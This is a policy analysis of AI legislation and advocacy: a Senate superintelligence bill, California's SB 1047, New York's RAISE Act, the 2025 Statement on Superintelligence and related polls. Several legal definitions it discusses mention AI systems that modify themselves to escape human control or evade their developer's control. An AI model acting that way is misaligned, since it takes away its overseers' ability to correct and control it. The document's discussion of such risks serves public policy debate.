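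The bill defines superintelligence as AI that has three traits or could easily be modified to have them. It operates autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The bill does not prohibit such a system. The program would help Congress judge whether AI was likely to reach that point, and would draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Republican senators such as Hawley rarely put government ownership of an industry in a bill, even as an option.

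The seven-year end date applies only to the program. The duty to participate and the bar on deployment have no end date, though the duty to participate would presumably have no effect once the program ended.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. The tracking site LegisLetter still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. Another tracking site, The Lobby News, lists hearings on the bill in the Homeland Security Committee. This is probably an error, because the official text and LegisLetter show no referral to that committee.

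### Would prior approval favor large companies?

Critics of prior approval usually say that it protects the leading companies. A large laboratory can hire lawyers and safety staff to prepare applications and pay its engineers while it waits for a decision, but a start-up might run out of money while waiting. The model bill would add to this advantage, because its scoring factors include an applicant's resources and reputation. Zvi, who broadly favored the bill, thought this could keep out newcomers or let an administration punish a company it disliked. Chilson added that the agency would be funded partly by the fees and fines it collected, which would give it a reason to impose more of them.

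The drafters anticipated some of this criticism. They included a fast-track form of under two pages for specialized tools such as weather forecasting and fraud detection, exempted research and open-source projects from application fees, and promised support for small businesses. Green-Lowe accused Chilson of misleading readers by suggesting that the bill would broadly regulate harmless systems. Romney and his cosponsors wrote that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", but only in a nonbinding statement of Congress's opinion.

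The compute threshold is a better answer than either. Few start-ups can afford 10^26 operations, and a company that can will hardly notice the cost of an application. The threshold works less well for companies that adapt other people's models, because Romney's bill counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further for a particular use) as a developer. A two-person company that adapted a large open-source model to answer tax law questions might therefore have the same legal duties as the laboratory that built it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers only someone who "substantially modifies" a model, which excludes minor changes, though it does not define "substantially". A similar limit would fix most of the problem in Romney's bill.

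The complaint that approval slows research applies mainly to the model bill, which would require permits before frontier experiments could begin and new permits when researchers substantially changed their plans. The two Senate bills would leave training and internal research mostly alone, but they would also let a company use a dangerous model internally, where it could still escape, be stolen or help to build a more dangerous successor. A legislature can't fully avoid both slowing research and allowing these internal risks.

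Open-source developers have a more fundamental objection. The model legislation would score deployment applications on whether the developer can monitor users, shut the model down and prevent others from removing its safeguards, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can do none of these. Green-Lowe replied that regulators would have to apply the rules fairly to open approaches. Zvi thought that an open model in the high tier would be rejected even if the rules were applied fairly, and that this was right if such models were really dangerous. His reading is more convincing. The bill would in practice forbid the open release of most frontier models, and its drafters should have defended that explicitly.

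Supporters of prior approval argue that wrongly delaying a safe model deprives the public of some months of its benefits, while releasing a dangerous one may do permanent harm. For that reason Zvi disliked the model bill's appeals, which give a developer several chances to overturn a correct refusal. Jules Robins, another reader whom he quotes, welcomed a provision that gives a second official in the agency legal standing to challenge an administrator who was too lenient. The case for prior approval assumes that examiners can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If they can't, the regulator will either approve nearly everything, which makes the licensing law a formality, or hold up nearly everything, which makes it a ban.

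The model bill also drew a constitutional objection from Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who called it a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak. American courts rarely allow these. Zvi answered that such critics say this about every bill, which may be true but doesn't show that they are wrong about this one. The outcome would depend on whether judges treated a model as speech or as a product, and the case for speech is probably strongest when a developer publishes the weights. The drafters made their position harder to defend by trying to limit the courts. One clause would stop judges from weakening a rule that tightened the standards unless there was "clear and convincing evidence" that weakening it was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Another, which even Zvi wanted removed, would let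 the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected if the agency changed one important threshold or penalty by 20 percent.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an administration that had steered AI policy toward deregulation since the start of President Trump's second term. But in August 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the same administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants Congress to regulate frontier AI, so it has an interest in making the existing arrangement look arbitrary. If its description is accurate, developers needed the government's permission in practice even without a licensing law, and they lacked the published standards, 90-day deadlines and appeals that Romney's bill would have given them.

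## State bills that barred the release of unsafe models: California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

Two state legislatures went further than Congress. California's passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and New York's passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Both bills would have made it illegal to release a model that was too dangerous. Neither was a moratorium, because developers could have trained models of any size and released the safe ones without permission. The laws that the two states eventually enacted do not include this conditional ban.

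### The release bar in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, would be covered. Its training would cost about $230 million, assuming that a chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second rents for $2 an hour.

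The dollar test would have raised the effective compute threshold as chips got cheaper, which is the wrong direction if better algorithms are also making each operation more useful. At that price, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. If the price halved, they would cost $69 million, and a developer could use up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the number of operations every year, but the $100 million floor would have stayed, adjusted only for inflation.

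Before starting to train Heron, its developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", meaning stop the training, the model and every modified version under its control. This requirement did not cover copies on other people's computers. The bill also required the developer to write down the conditions under which it would use this ability. No official would have had the power to order a shutdown under the bill, although a court could have issued an injunction. The bill required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer who was training or running a model.

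Under section 22603(c), a developer could not release a covered model, or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

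SB 1047's bar on internal use made it stricter than the federal bills in one respect. If tests showed that Heron could help a novice build a biological weapon and that its safeguards often failed, the company could not have used the model to write code for its own engineers while it looked for a fix.

But the company would have judged the risk itself. It would have had to assess the model before release, keep the results, and send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. An Attorney General who disagreed with the company's judgment would have had to sue. He could have asked for an injunction at once, but he could have sought the main civil penalty only if the violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been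 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or about $23 million for Heron, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

"Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, but courts routinely use similar language in negligence cases. A company that carelessly released a dangerous model could probably already be sued after people were hurt. The bar on release would have added a clear ground for going to court before anyone was hurt.

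### New York's version

The RAISE Act forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the same 10^26 and $100 million thresholds as California's bill, and also covered smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output at a cost of more than $5 million. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. As in California's bill, "deploy" included most internal use.

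New York's bill did not require a shutdown capability, but its penalties were in one way tougher than California's. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one without showing that anyone had been hurt. She could also ask for an injunction.

All three versions of New York's RAISE Act barred the release of unsafe models in the same words, but legislators weakened the surrounding text. The State Senate's first version, from March 2025, required annual outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers. The 3 June version kept both provisions, but legislators removed them in the 9 June version. They also narrowed the definition of critical harm in that last revision. Earlier versions counted harm that a person inflicted with a model's help if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely. The final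 version counted such harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable. Fewer models pose an unreasonable risk of harm under the narrower definition, so the bar was already weaker when the bill reached the governor.

### The votes

California's Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The Assembly then amended the bill, so the Senate had to vote again. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one member to nine over the summer, even though amendments had softened the bill. One amendment gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier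 Models inside an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to Plural's tracking page *S 6953*. The Senate vote was nearly unanimous, the privacy association IAPP reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, and it came while Congress was considering whether to block state AI laws altogether. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists 17 Senate sponsors, including two Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo.

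### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He gave three main reasons in his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. It ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". It was also not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

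He rejected two objections that opponents often make, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. His message does not mention the bill's ban on releasing unsafe models.

Newsom's argument about small models is a weak reason for a veto. If small models are dangerous too, the remedy is to cover them as well, rather than leave out the large ones. His point about basic functions is stronger, since a developer would have had to meet the bill's requirements even if it sold Heron only to summarize emails. But the same model can also help design a pathogen, which is why the bill regulated models rather than tasks.

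Newsom's stated reasons for the veto look incomplete given what he signed a year later. On 29 September 2025 he approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also by Wiener. Like SB 1047, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether a company sells them for emails or for hospitals. If the focus on size had been the decisive problem, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. SB 53 differs mainly in that it doesn't bar releases or require a shutdown capability or audits. It's reasonable to infer that these duties, or the industry's opposition to them, mattered more in 2024 than Newsom acknowledged in his veto message. He could answer that a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers only paperwork, and that in the meantime he had taken advice from Fei-Fei Li and other researchers. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)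 reported their involvement the day after the veto.

The Legislature did not try to override the veto. An override requires a two-thirds vote in both houses, and there had not been one since 1979, according to CalMatters (2024). The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, enough for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the 54 required. The last entry on FastDemocracy's tracking page for the bill still lists the veto as awaiting consideration.

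### How the bar left New York's law

Unlike California's governor, New York's can seek changes to a bill through a practice called a chapter amendment. She tells legislative leaders what she wants changed, signs the original bill, and relies on them to pass a second bill with the changes. No law requires the Legislature to honor such an agreement, but no legislature has dared to break one, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul had used the practice more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven bills.

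The bill reached Hochul's desk on 9 December 2025, 180 days after it passed, and she signed it on 19 December. The text she signed conditionally banned the release of AI models, but nobody involved expected the ban to last. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, celebrated that day in a press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), but described the agreed replacement instead of the signed text. They praised fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while the signed text allowed $30 million.

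The replacement is Assembly bill 9449, with an identical Senate bill, S. 8828. Its text, published by the New York State Legislature, repeals everything the first bill had added and substitutes a new article that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new article has no equivalent of the first bill's ban on unsafe deployment. The encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* attributes the ban's removal to the negotiations with Hochul. BillTrack50's summary of the signed bill still lists the ban, so readers can easily miss the change.

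Hochul presented the final act as building on California's framework to give the two states a common standard. Its main definitions, list of required documents and $500 million revenue test do closely follow SB 53. A common standard benefits companies, but that doesn't by itself explain why New York dropped the bar on releasing unsafe models, since the state kept other rules that are stricter than California's.

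### Publishing instead of holding back

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on releasing an unsafe model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

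SB 53 and the new RAISE Act rely on disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. It must also report serious incidents to the state. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. New York's law allows the developer to publish this summary at the same time as the model, so officials have no chance to object before the release.

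Suppose again that Heron could help a novice build a biological weapon and that its safeguards often failed. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden the company to release Heron. Under the law that takes effect in 2027, the company may release Heron if it describes the danger truthfully and its own framework permits the release.

That last condition preserves a little of the earlier ban on releasing unsafe models. If a company's framework promises not to release models above a certain level of risk, breaking that promise carries a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore lower its standard and release Heron the same week.

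New York's final text bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not address whether the model is safe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, about one minute's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, plus any fees owed.

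The new law is stronger than the June text in some respects. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 people, rather than 100, and it expressly covers a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect these summaries and can write rules, but mostly about reporting, so it probably could not restore the bar on releasing unsafe models on its own.

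Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody can yet measure an unreasonable risk well enough to ban it, and that published assessments will produce the evidence for a better law. A company that admits its model is dangerous also gives evidence to anyone who sues it later. These are good arguments for requiring disclosure, but not against barring unsafe models as well. The Attorney General could have used the same assessments to decide when to seek an injunction.

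### Who lobbied

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also backed it, as did the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Musk and Bengio had both signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, so some supporters of a general halt were willing to accept a much narrower one.

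Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law promises the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. If so, the bill should have required little more of a company that was already keeping its promises. The companies that opposed it evidently saw a large difference between a promise they could interpret themselves and a duty the Attorney General could enforce in court.

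After the veto, the state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position as its global center. Three of the bill's supporters, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024), argued that the veto was a setback for the whole world because 32 of the top 50 AI companies are in California. Newsom cited the same figure in his veto message, as something to protect.

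City & State New York (2025) described intense last-minute lobbying against New York's RAISE Act by "billionaire-backed tech companies". The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. The sponsors had reason to make their opponents sound powerful, but the news report supports their general claim that the lobbying was intense. The Legislature passed the bill anyway, and its opponents then had six more months in which they needed to persuade only the governor.

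### Do governors remove what legislatures pass?

Supporters of a halt could conclude from SB 1047 and the RAISE Act that legislatures pass conditional bans and governors remove them. On the surface, both bills fit that pattern.

Newsom vetoed all of SB 1047, and his stated reasons did not mention its bar on releasing unsafe models. Wiener and the Legislature then chose to pass SB 53 without such a bar. In New York, the governor had a clearer role in removing the bar, but the Legislature still had to pass the repeal. Legislators in both states had also weakened their bills in other ways before either governor acted.

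Newsom vetoed about 16 percent of the bills passed in 2024, according to CalMatters, and MultiState put the share of bills that Hochul changed through chapter amendments at about one in seven. If SB 1047 and the RAISE Act had been typical, unrelated bills, the chance of the first being vetoed and the second amended would have been 0.16 × 1/7, or about 2 percent, which is too low to blame on bad luck alone. But most bills have no rich opponents, so a fairer comparison would be with other bills that a major local industry fought to the end. Governors probably veto or rewrite those much more often, whether or not they contain a ban.

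The two cases are also not independent, since New York's final law follows the model California had adopted three months earlier. Even if they were independent, two cases would prove little, because governors who removed such bars only half the time would still remove both a quarter of the time. The first half of the claim is also based only on bills that passed. Any conditional ban that died in committee in another state would count against it.

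The two bills show that a ban on releasing dangerous models can pass the legislatures of large states, including California, where most of the AI companies are based, and can attract some Republican support. They also show that a governor who wants an AI safety law can get one without the ban, a compromise that the bill's sponsor accepted in both states.

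## The 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, two and a half years after its open letter, the Future of Life Institute published the much shorter Statement on Superintelligence. A separate group had called for international "red lines" on AI a month earlier. In one sentence, the signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in".

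According to its preamble, which Zvi reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The organizers were gathering supporters rather than drafting a law, so the statement, like the 2023 letter, is among the proposals furthest from legislation.

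The statement's preamble and the institute's announcement define superintelligence differently. The preamble defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The announcement, which Hardin (2026) reposted in March 2026 as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, sets the threshold at "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at 60 percent of such tasks would therefore count as superintelligence under the announcement but not under the preamble.

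### Who signed

Hundreds of people had signed the statement by its launch, and tens of thousands by the end of the year. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Wozniak, who had signed the 2023 letter, signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton and four other Nobel laureates joined them. The announcement does not list Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the 2023 letter.

This time the institute recruited signatories from well outside technology and the universities. They included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, influential conservative broadcasters in the United States; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI; and Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Former officials also signed, including Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Bush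 and Obama; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

Bengio and Moore agree on the ban but apparently not on whether it should ever end. Bengio talks about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which implies he expects to get there. Moore calls creating such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", so a scientific consensus on safety would presumably not change his mind. A sentence that leaves the end date open can satisfy both men, but a bill might not, because its drafters would have to decide how easy the ban should be to lift.

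In March 2026 the institute organized a longer text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which repeats the call for a prohibition and also demands safety testing and criminal liability for executives. It had more than a million signatures by September 2026, but the signatories were endorsing all of its demands, and some may have cared little about superintelligence.

### Compared with the 2023 letter

| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
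|---|---|---|
| Object | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | Until both conditions hold |
| Addressee | AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories did not act | Nobody by name |
| Burden of proof | Developers could resume without showing that anything was safe | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence must first win over scientists and the public |

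The 2023 pause letter would have stopped the next big training run at every leading laboratory, while the 2025 statement might have had no immediate effect if a government had adopted it. Nobody had built a superintelligence, and companies could have kept selling their existing products. The statement was probably easier to sign because it calls for a longer halt to a more distant technology.

How much work the prohibition would stop depends on what "development" means. According to the statement's preamble, many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. If development includes all research with that aim, a large part of their work would immediately become illegal. If it means only the training run that finally produces superintelligence, the ban would take effect only when someone could predict that a run would do so.

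The burden of proof is the bigger change, because under the statement ignorance keeps the ban in place.

The statement also drops the request for a voluntary pause, which no company granted in 2023. It calls instead for a prohibition, which only governments can impose, but doesn't specify which governments.

### The two conditions as law

Russell denied that the statement was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "experts want to ban it". Tegmark's description is closer to the text. A developer can meet a safety requirement by its own efforts, as a drug company does when its trials succeed. Under the statement, a developer with an excellent safety case would still have to wait until most scientists believed it and the public approved. Russell's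 description loosely fits the condition about scientists but hardly fits the one about public approval.

Somebody would have to certify the scientific consensus. A legislature could give the job to a national academy, an appointed panel or a regulator, or order a survey of researchers. In each case, someone would have to decide who counts as a scientist. Many of the people who know most about frontier models have a conflict of interest because they work for the companies that want to build them, but excluding these people would remove much of the expertise.

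The law would also need to specify what share of specialists must agree, or at least how to treat dissent. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 specialists expected a new system to be safe and the other 50 expected it to kill everyone. Most people would call 95 percent a broad consensus, but no regulator would certify an airliner that 5 percent of specialists expected to crash. A drafter could avoid this problem by asking the specialists for a probability of catastrophe and setting a maximum, though their estimates would be little better than guesses until they had a specific design to assess.

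Public buy-in is even harder to measure. The United States has no national referendum, and poll results vary widely with the question asked. The obvious measure is a vote in Congress, but Congress could repeal the ban without meeting its conditions, as it could with Sanders's data center moratorium, so requiring public buy-in would add almost nothing in domestic law. The requirement would have more effect in a treaty or in a law that let a regulator lift the ban, because the regulator could not then act on scientific advice alone.

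Legislators have used both kinds of test before. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can add a substance to food without prior approval if qualified experts generally recognize it as safe for that use. The experts need not be unanimous. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration found that there was no longer a consensus that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were safe. It also matters who certifies the consensus. For decades companies could decide for themselves that experts agreed, without telling the agency.

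Oregon law is a closer match to the 2025 statement. Under a measure voters approved in 1980, the state cannot license a nuclear power plant until the federal government has licensed a repository for the plant's high-level waste and the state's voters have approved the plant in an election. Like the statement, the measure sets one technical condition and one democratic condition, but Oregon's drafters made both easy to check, because the federal government issues the license and officials count the votes.

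### The critics and the organizers

Critics are right that the statement's text is vague. It contains no threshold, enforcer or penalty, and many lawyers doubt that a statute can define superintelligence at all. The organizers can answer that a one-sentence statement is meant to show support and that drafting comes later. That is a fair defense of leaving out thresholds and penalties, but a weaker one for the vagueness of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition, since those are the only legal detail the organizers chose to include.

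A second complaint is that nobody could prove what the statement requires. Bengio's explanation strengthens this complaint, because he wants systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and engineers can't prove that even about simple tools like ladders. The statement itself asks only for safety and control, which is more reasonable. But the most convincing evidence that people can control a superintelligence would come from building one, which the ban forbids. Researchers could still develop theory and test control methods on weaker systems. That might persuade most scientists, or they might argue for decades about whether the results apply to superintelligence.

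If it did, the prohibition would in effect be permanent, as PauseAI's conditional halt might be. Oregon's experience supports the critics. More than 45 years after the vote, the country has no permanent repository for high-level waste, and nobody has built another nuclear plant in the state. High costs would probably have stopped most of those plants anyway, but a developer that wanted to build one could not have met the first condition through its own actions.

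Russell replies that the developers themselves see a significant chance that this technology will cause human extinction, and asks whether adequate safety measures are "too much to ask". That will not persuade people who think the risk is tiny and expect a ban to delay medical and scientific progress by decades. The institute tries to reassure them by arguing that controllable, specialized AI tools can deliver the benefits in health, energy and education. That may be true of many benefits, but it is a prediction about research nobody has done yet and deserves the same skepticism as the companies' promises.

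Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, defended the demand for public buy-in by saying the companies had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable. "We did", he said, referring to a poll the institute released with the statement.

### The institute's own poll

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks and can improve itself. The description balanced "enormous benefits" against "extreme risks", but respondents also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. The description did not mention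 researchers who doubt this, which may have pushed some people toward caution.

The institute's headline figure was that 64 percent did not want superhuman AI until it was safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who would allow development once someone had confirmed that people could control it. (The newsletter's publisher receives money from the institute.) Only the 34 percent took roughly the statement's position, since the other 30 percent wanted something stricter.

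Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure he got by subtracting the 5 percent who wanted development "as quickly as possible". But the 95 percent includes about 11 percent who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and another 16 percent whose views the pollster classed as ambiguous. His claim overstates the poll's 64 percent result, which was already strong.

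The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, while 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents could support several approaches, including contradictory ones. Among those who worked in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52 percent also supported unrestricted development.

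Opposition was more common among people who knew more about AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current systems can do, and 72 percent of the high scorers wanted superhuman AI either never or only after proof of safety, compared with 49 percent of the low scorers. But people who called themselves experts or used AI daily were less concerned about superhuman AI.

### The polls of 2026

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's poll *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared support for a ban with support for two alternatives. The institute, a think tank that has polled on AI since 2023, recruited respondents from online panels and reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

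Several more polls came out in September, when some AI researchers were warning publicly that their work could kill everyone. Data for Progress asked about the pause and ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced but not yet introduced, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey by the London firm Public First for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for the pace of AI development. The Associated Press and the research center NORC asked whether that pace was too fast, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports their figures. The last poll, published on 30 October, was again by Bryson Gillette. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next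 Week*, reports that the firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 2,000 adults | When to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe, 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
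| Same poll | Same | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, Sept. 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, 13–15 Sept. 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risk, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 Sept. 2026 | Adults | What AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
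| AP-NORC, Sept. 2026 | Adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Bryson Gillette, late Sept. 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

### How the wording moves the answer

Among the same respondents in the June survey, support for the ban fell from 63 percent to 21 percent when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters who chose the ban were mostly rejecting the lack of rules. Its questions about local data centers support this conclusion, because the share who favored banning the centers fell from 57 to 38 percent once the alternative included safeguards.

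Quinnipiac also found that when people could choose to slow AI down, more of them chose that than chose to stop it. A YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), likewise found that Americans wanted slower development and that very few wanted to stop it completely. Public First did not offer a slowdown as an option, so its 48 percent for a pause probably includes many people who would have preferred a slowdown.

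The June question, however, described a halt to everything more powerful than today's systems, which is much closer to the 2023 letter, so the 21 percent does not measure support for a ban on superintelligence. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control, which is very nearly the first condition of the 2025 statement. Since 66 percent preferred standards to a ban, at least 48 percent of the sample must have both agreed with that condition and preferred standards (82 + 66 − 100).

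Those answers are compatible. The standards option included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, and if nobody knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence, the standard prohibits it as firmly as a ban would. Many voters may want what the 2025 statement calls for, but in the form of safety standards. But people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and 82 percent surely overestimates the share who would still support the rule after hearing the case against it.

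The 68 percent support for the Sanders and Casar proposal has a different weakness, because the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban and the result doesn't show how many people supported both. The poll does suggest that support extends beyond the left, since 63 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats were in favor. Public First found a wider gap, with Donald Trump's 2024 voters favoring a pause by 44 to 40 and voters on the left by 58 to 28.

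Surveys are therefore a poor way to measure "strong public buy-in", because whoever wrote the question could strongly influence whether the ban stayed in place.

The polls are also poor evidence of a trend. Opposition was 64 percent in a 2025 poll and 58 percent in Bryson Gillette's 2026 poll, but the later poll asked a different question of a different population, so the figures don't show that opposition fell. In August 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. AP-NORC's figures three years later were similar, at 64 and 8 percent. Americans seem to have been uneasy about the pace all along, and the campaign for a ban may have changed their minds less than its organizers hope.

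### Support and importance

A voter who supports a ban in a survey may not think about the issue again. AP-NORC found that about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports these findings. Only about half considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, the argument politicians most often use against a halt. But the respondents were rating goals for AI policy, not weighing AI against other concerns such as the cost of groceries.

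Just before the November 2026 midterms, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarized the polls as showing that voters were broadly wary of AI but did not yet rank it high among the issues that decided their votes. After the elections, *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, cited exit polls in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a decisive or central factor.

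The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the 56 percent needs confirmation from another source before anyone relies on it. The figure also combines AI with data centers, which many voters oppose because of noise and electricity use. According to ynet, the campaigners for regulation did well because they turned an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children's safety online and data centers near people's homes. A candidate could win votes by addressing those worries without taking a position on superintelligence.

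## Draft treaties to halt the development of superintelligence

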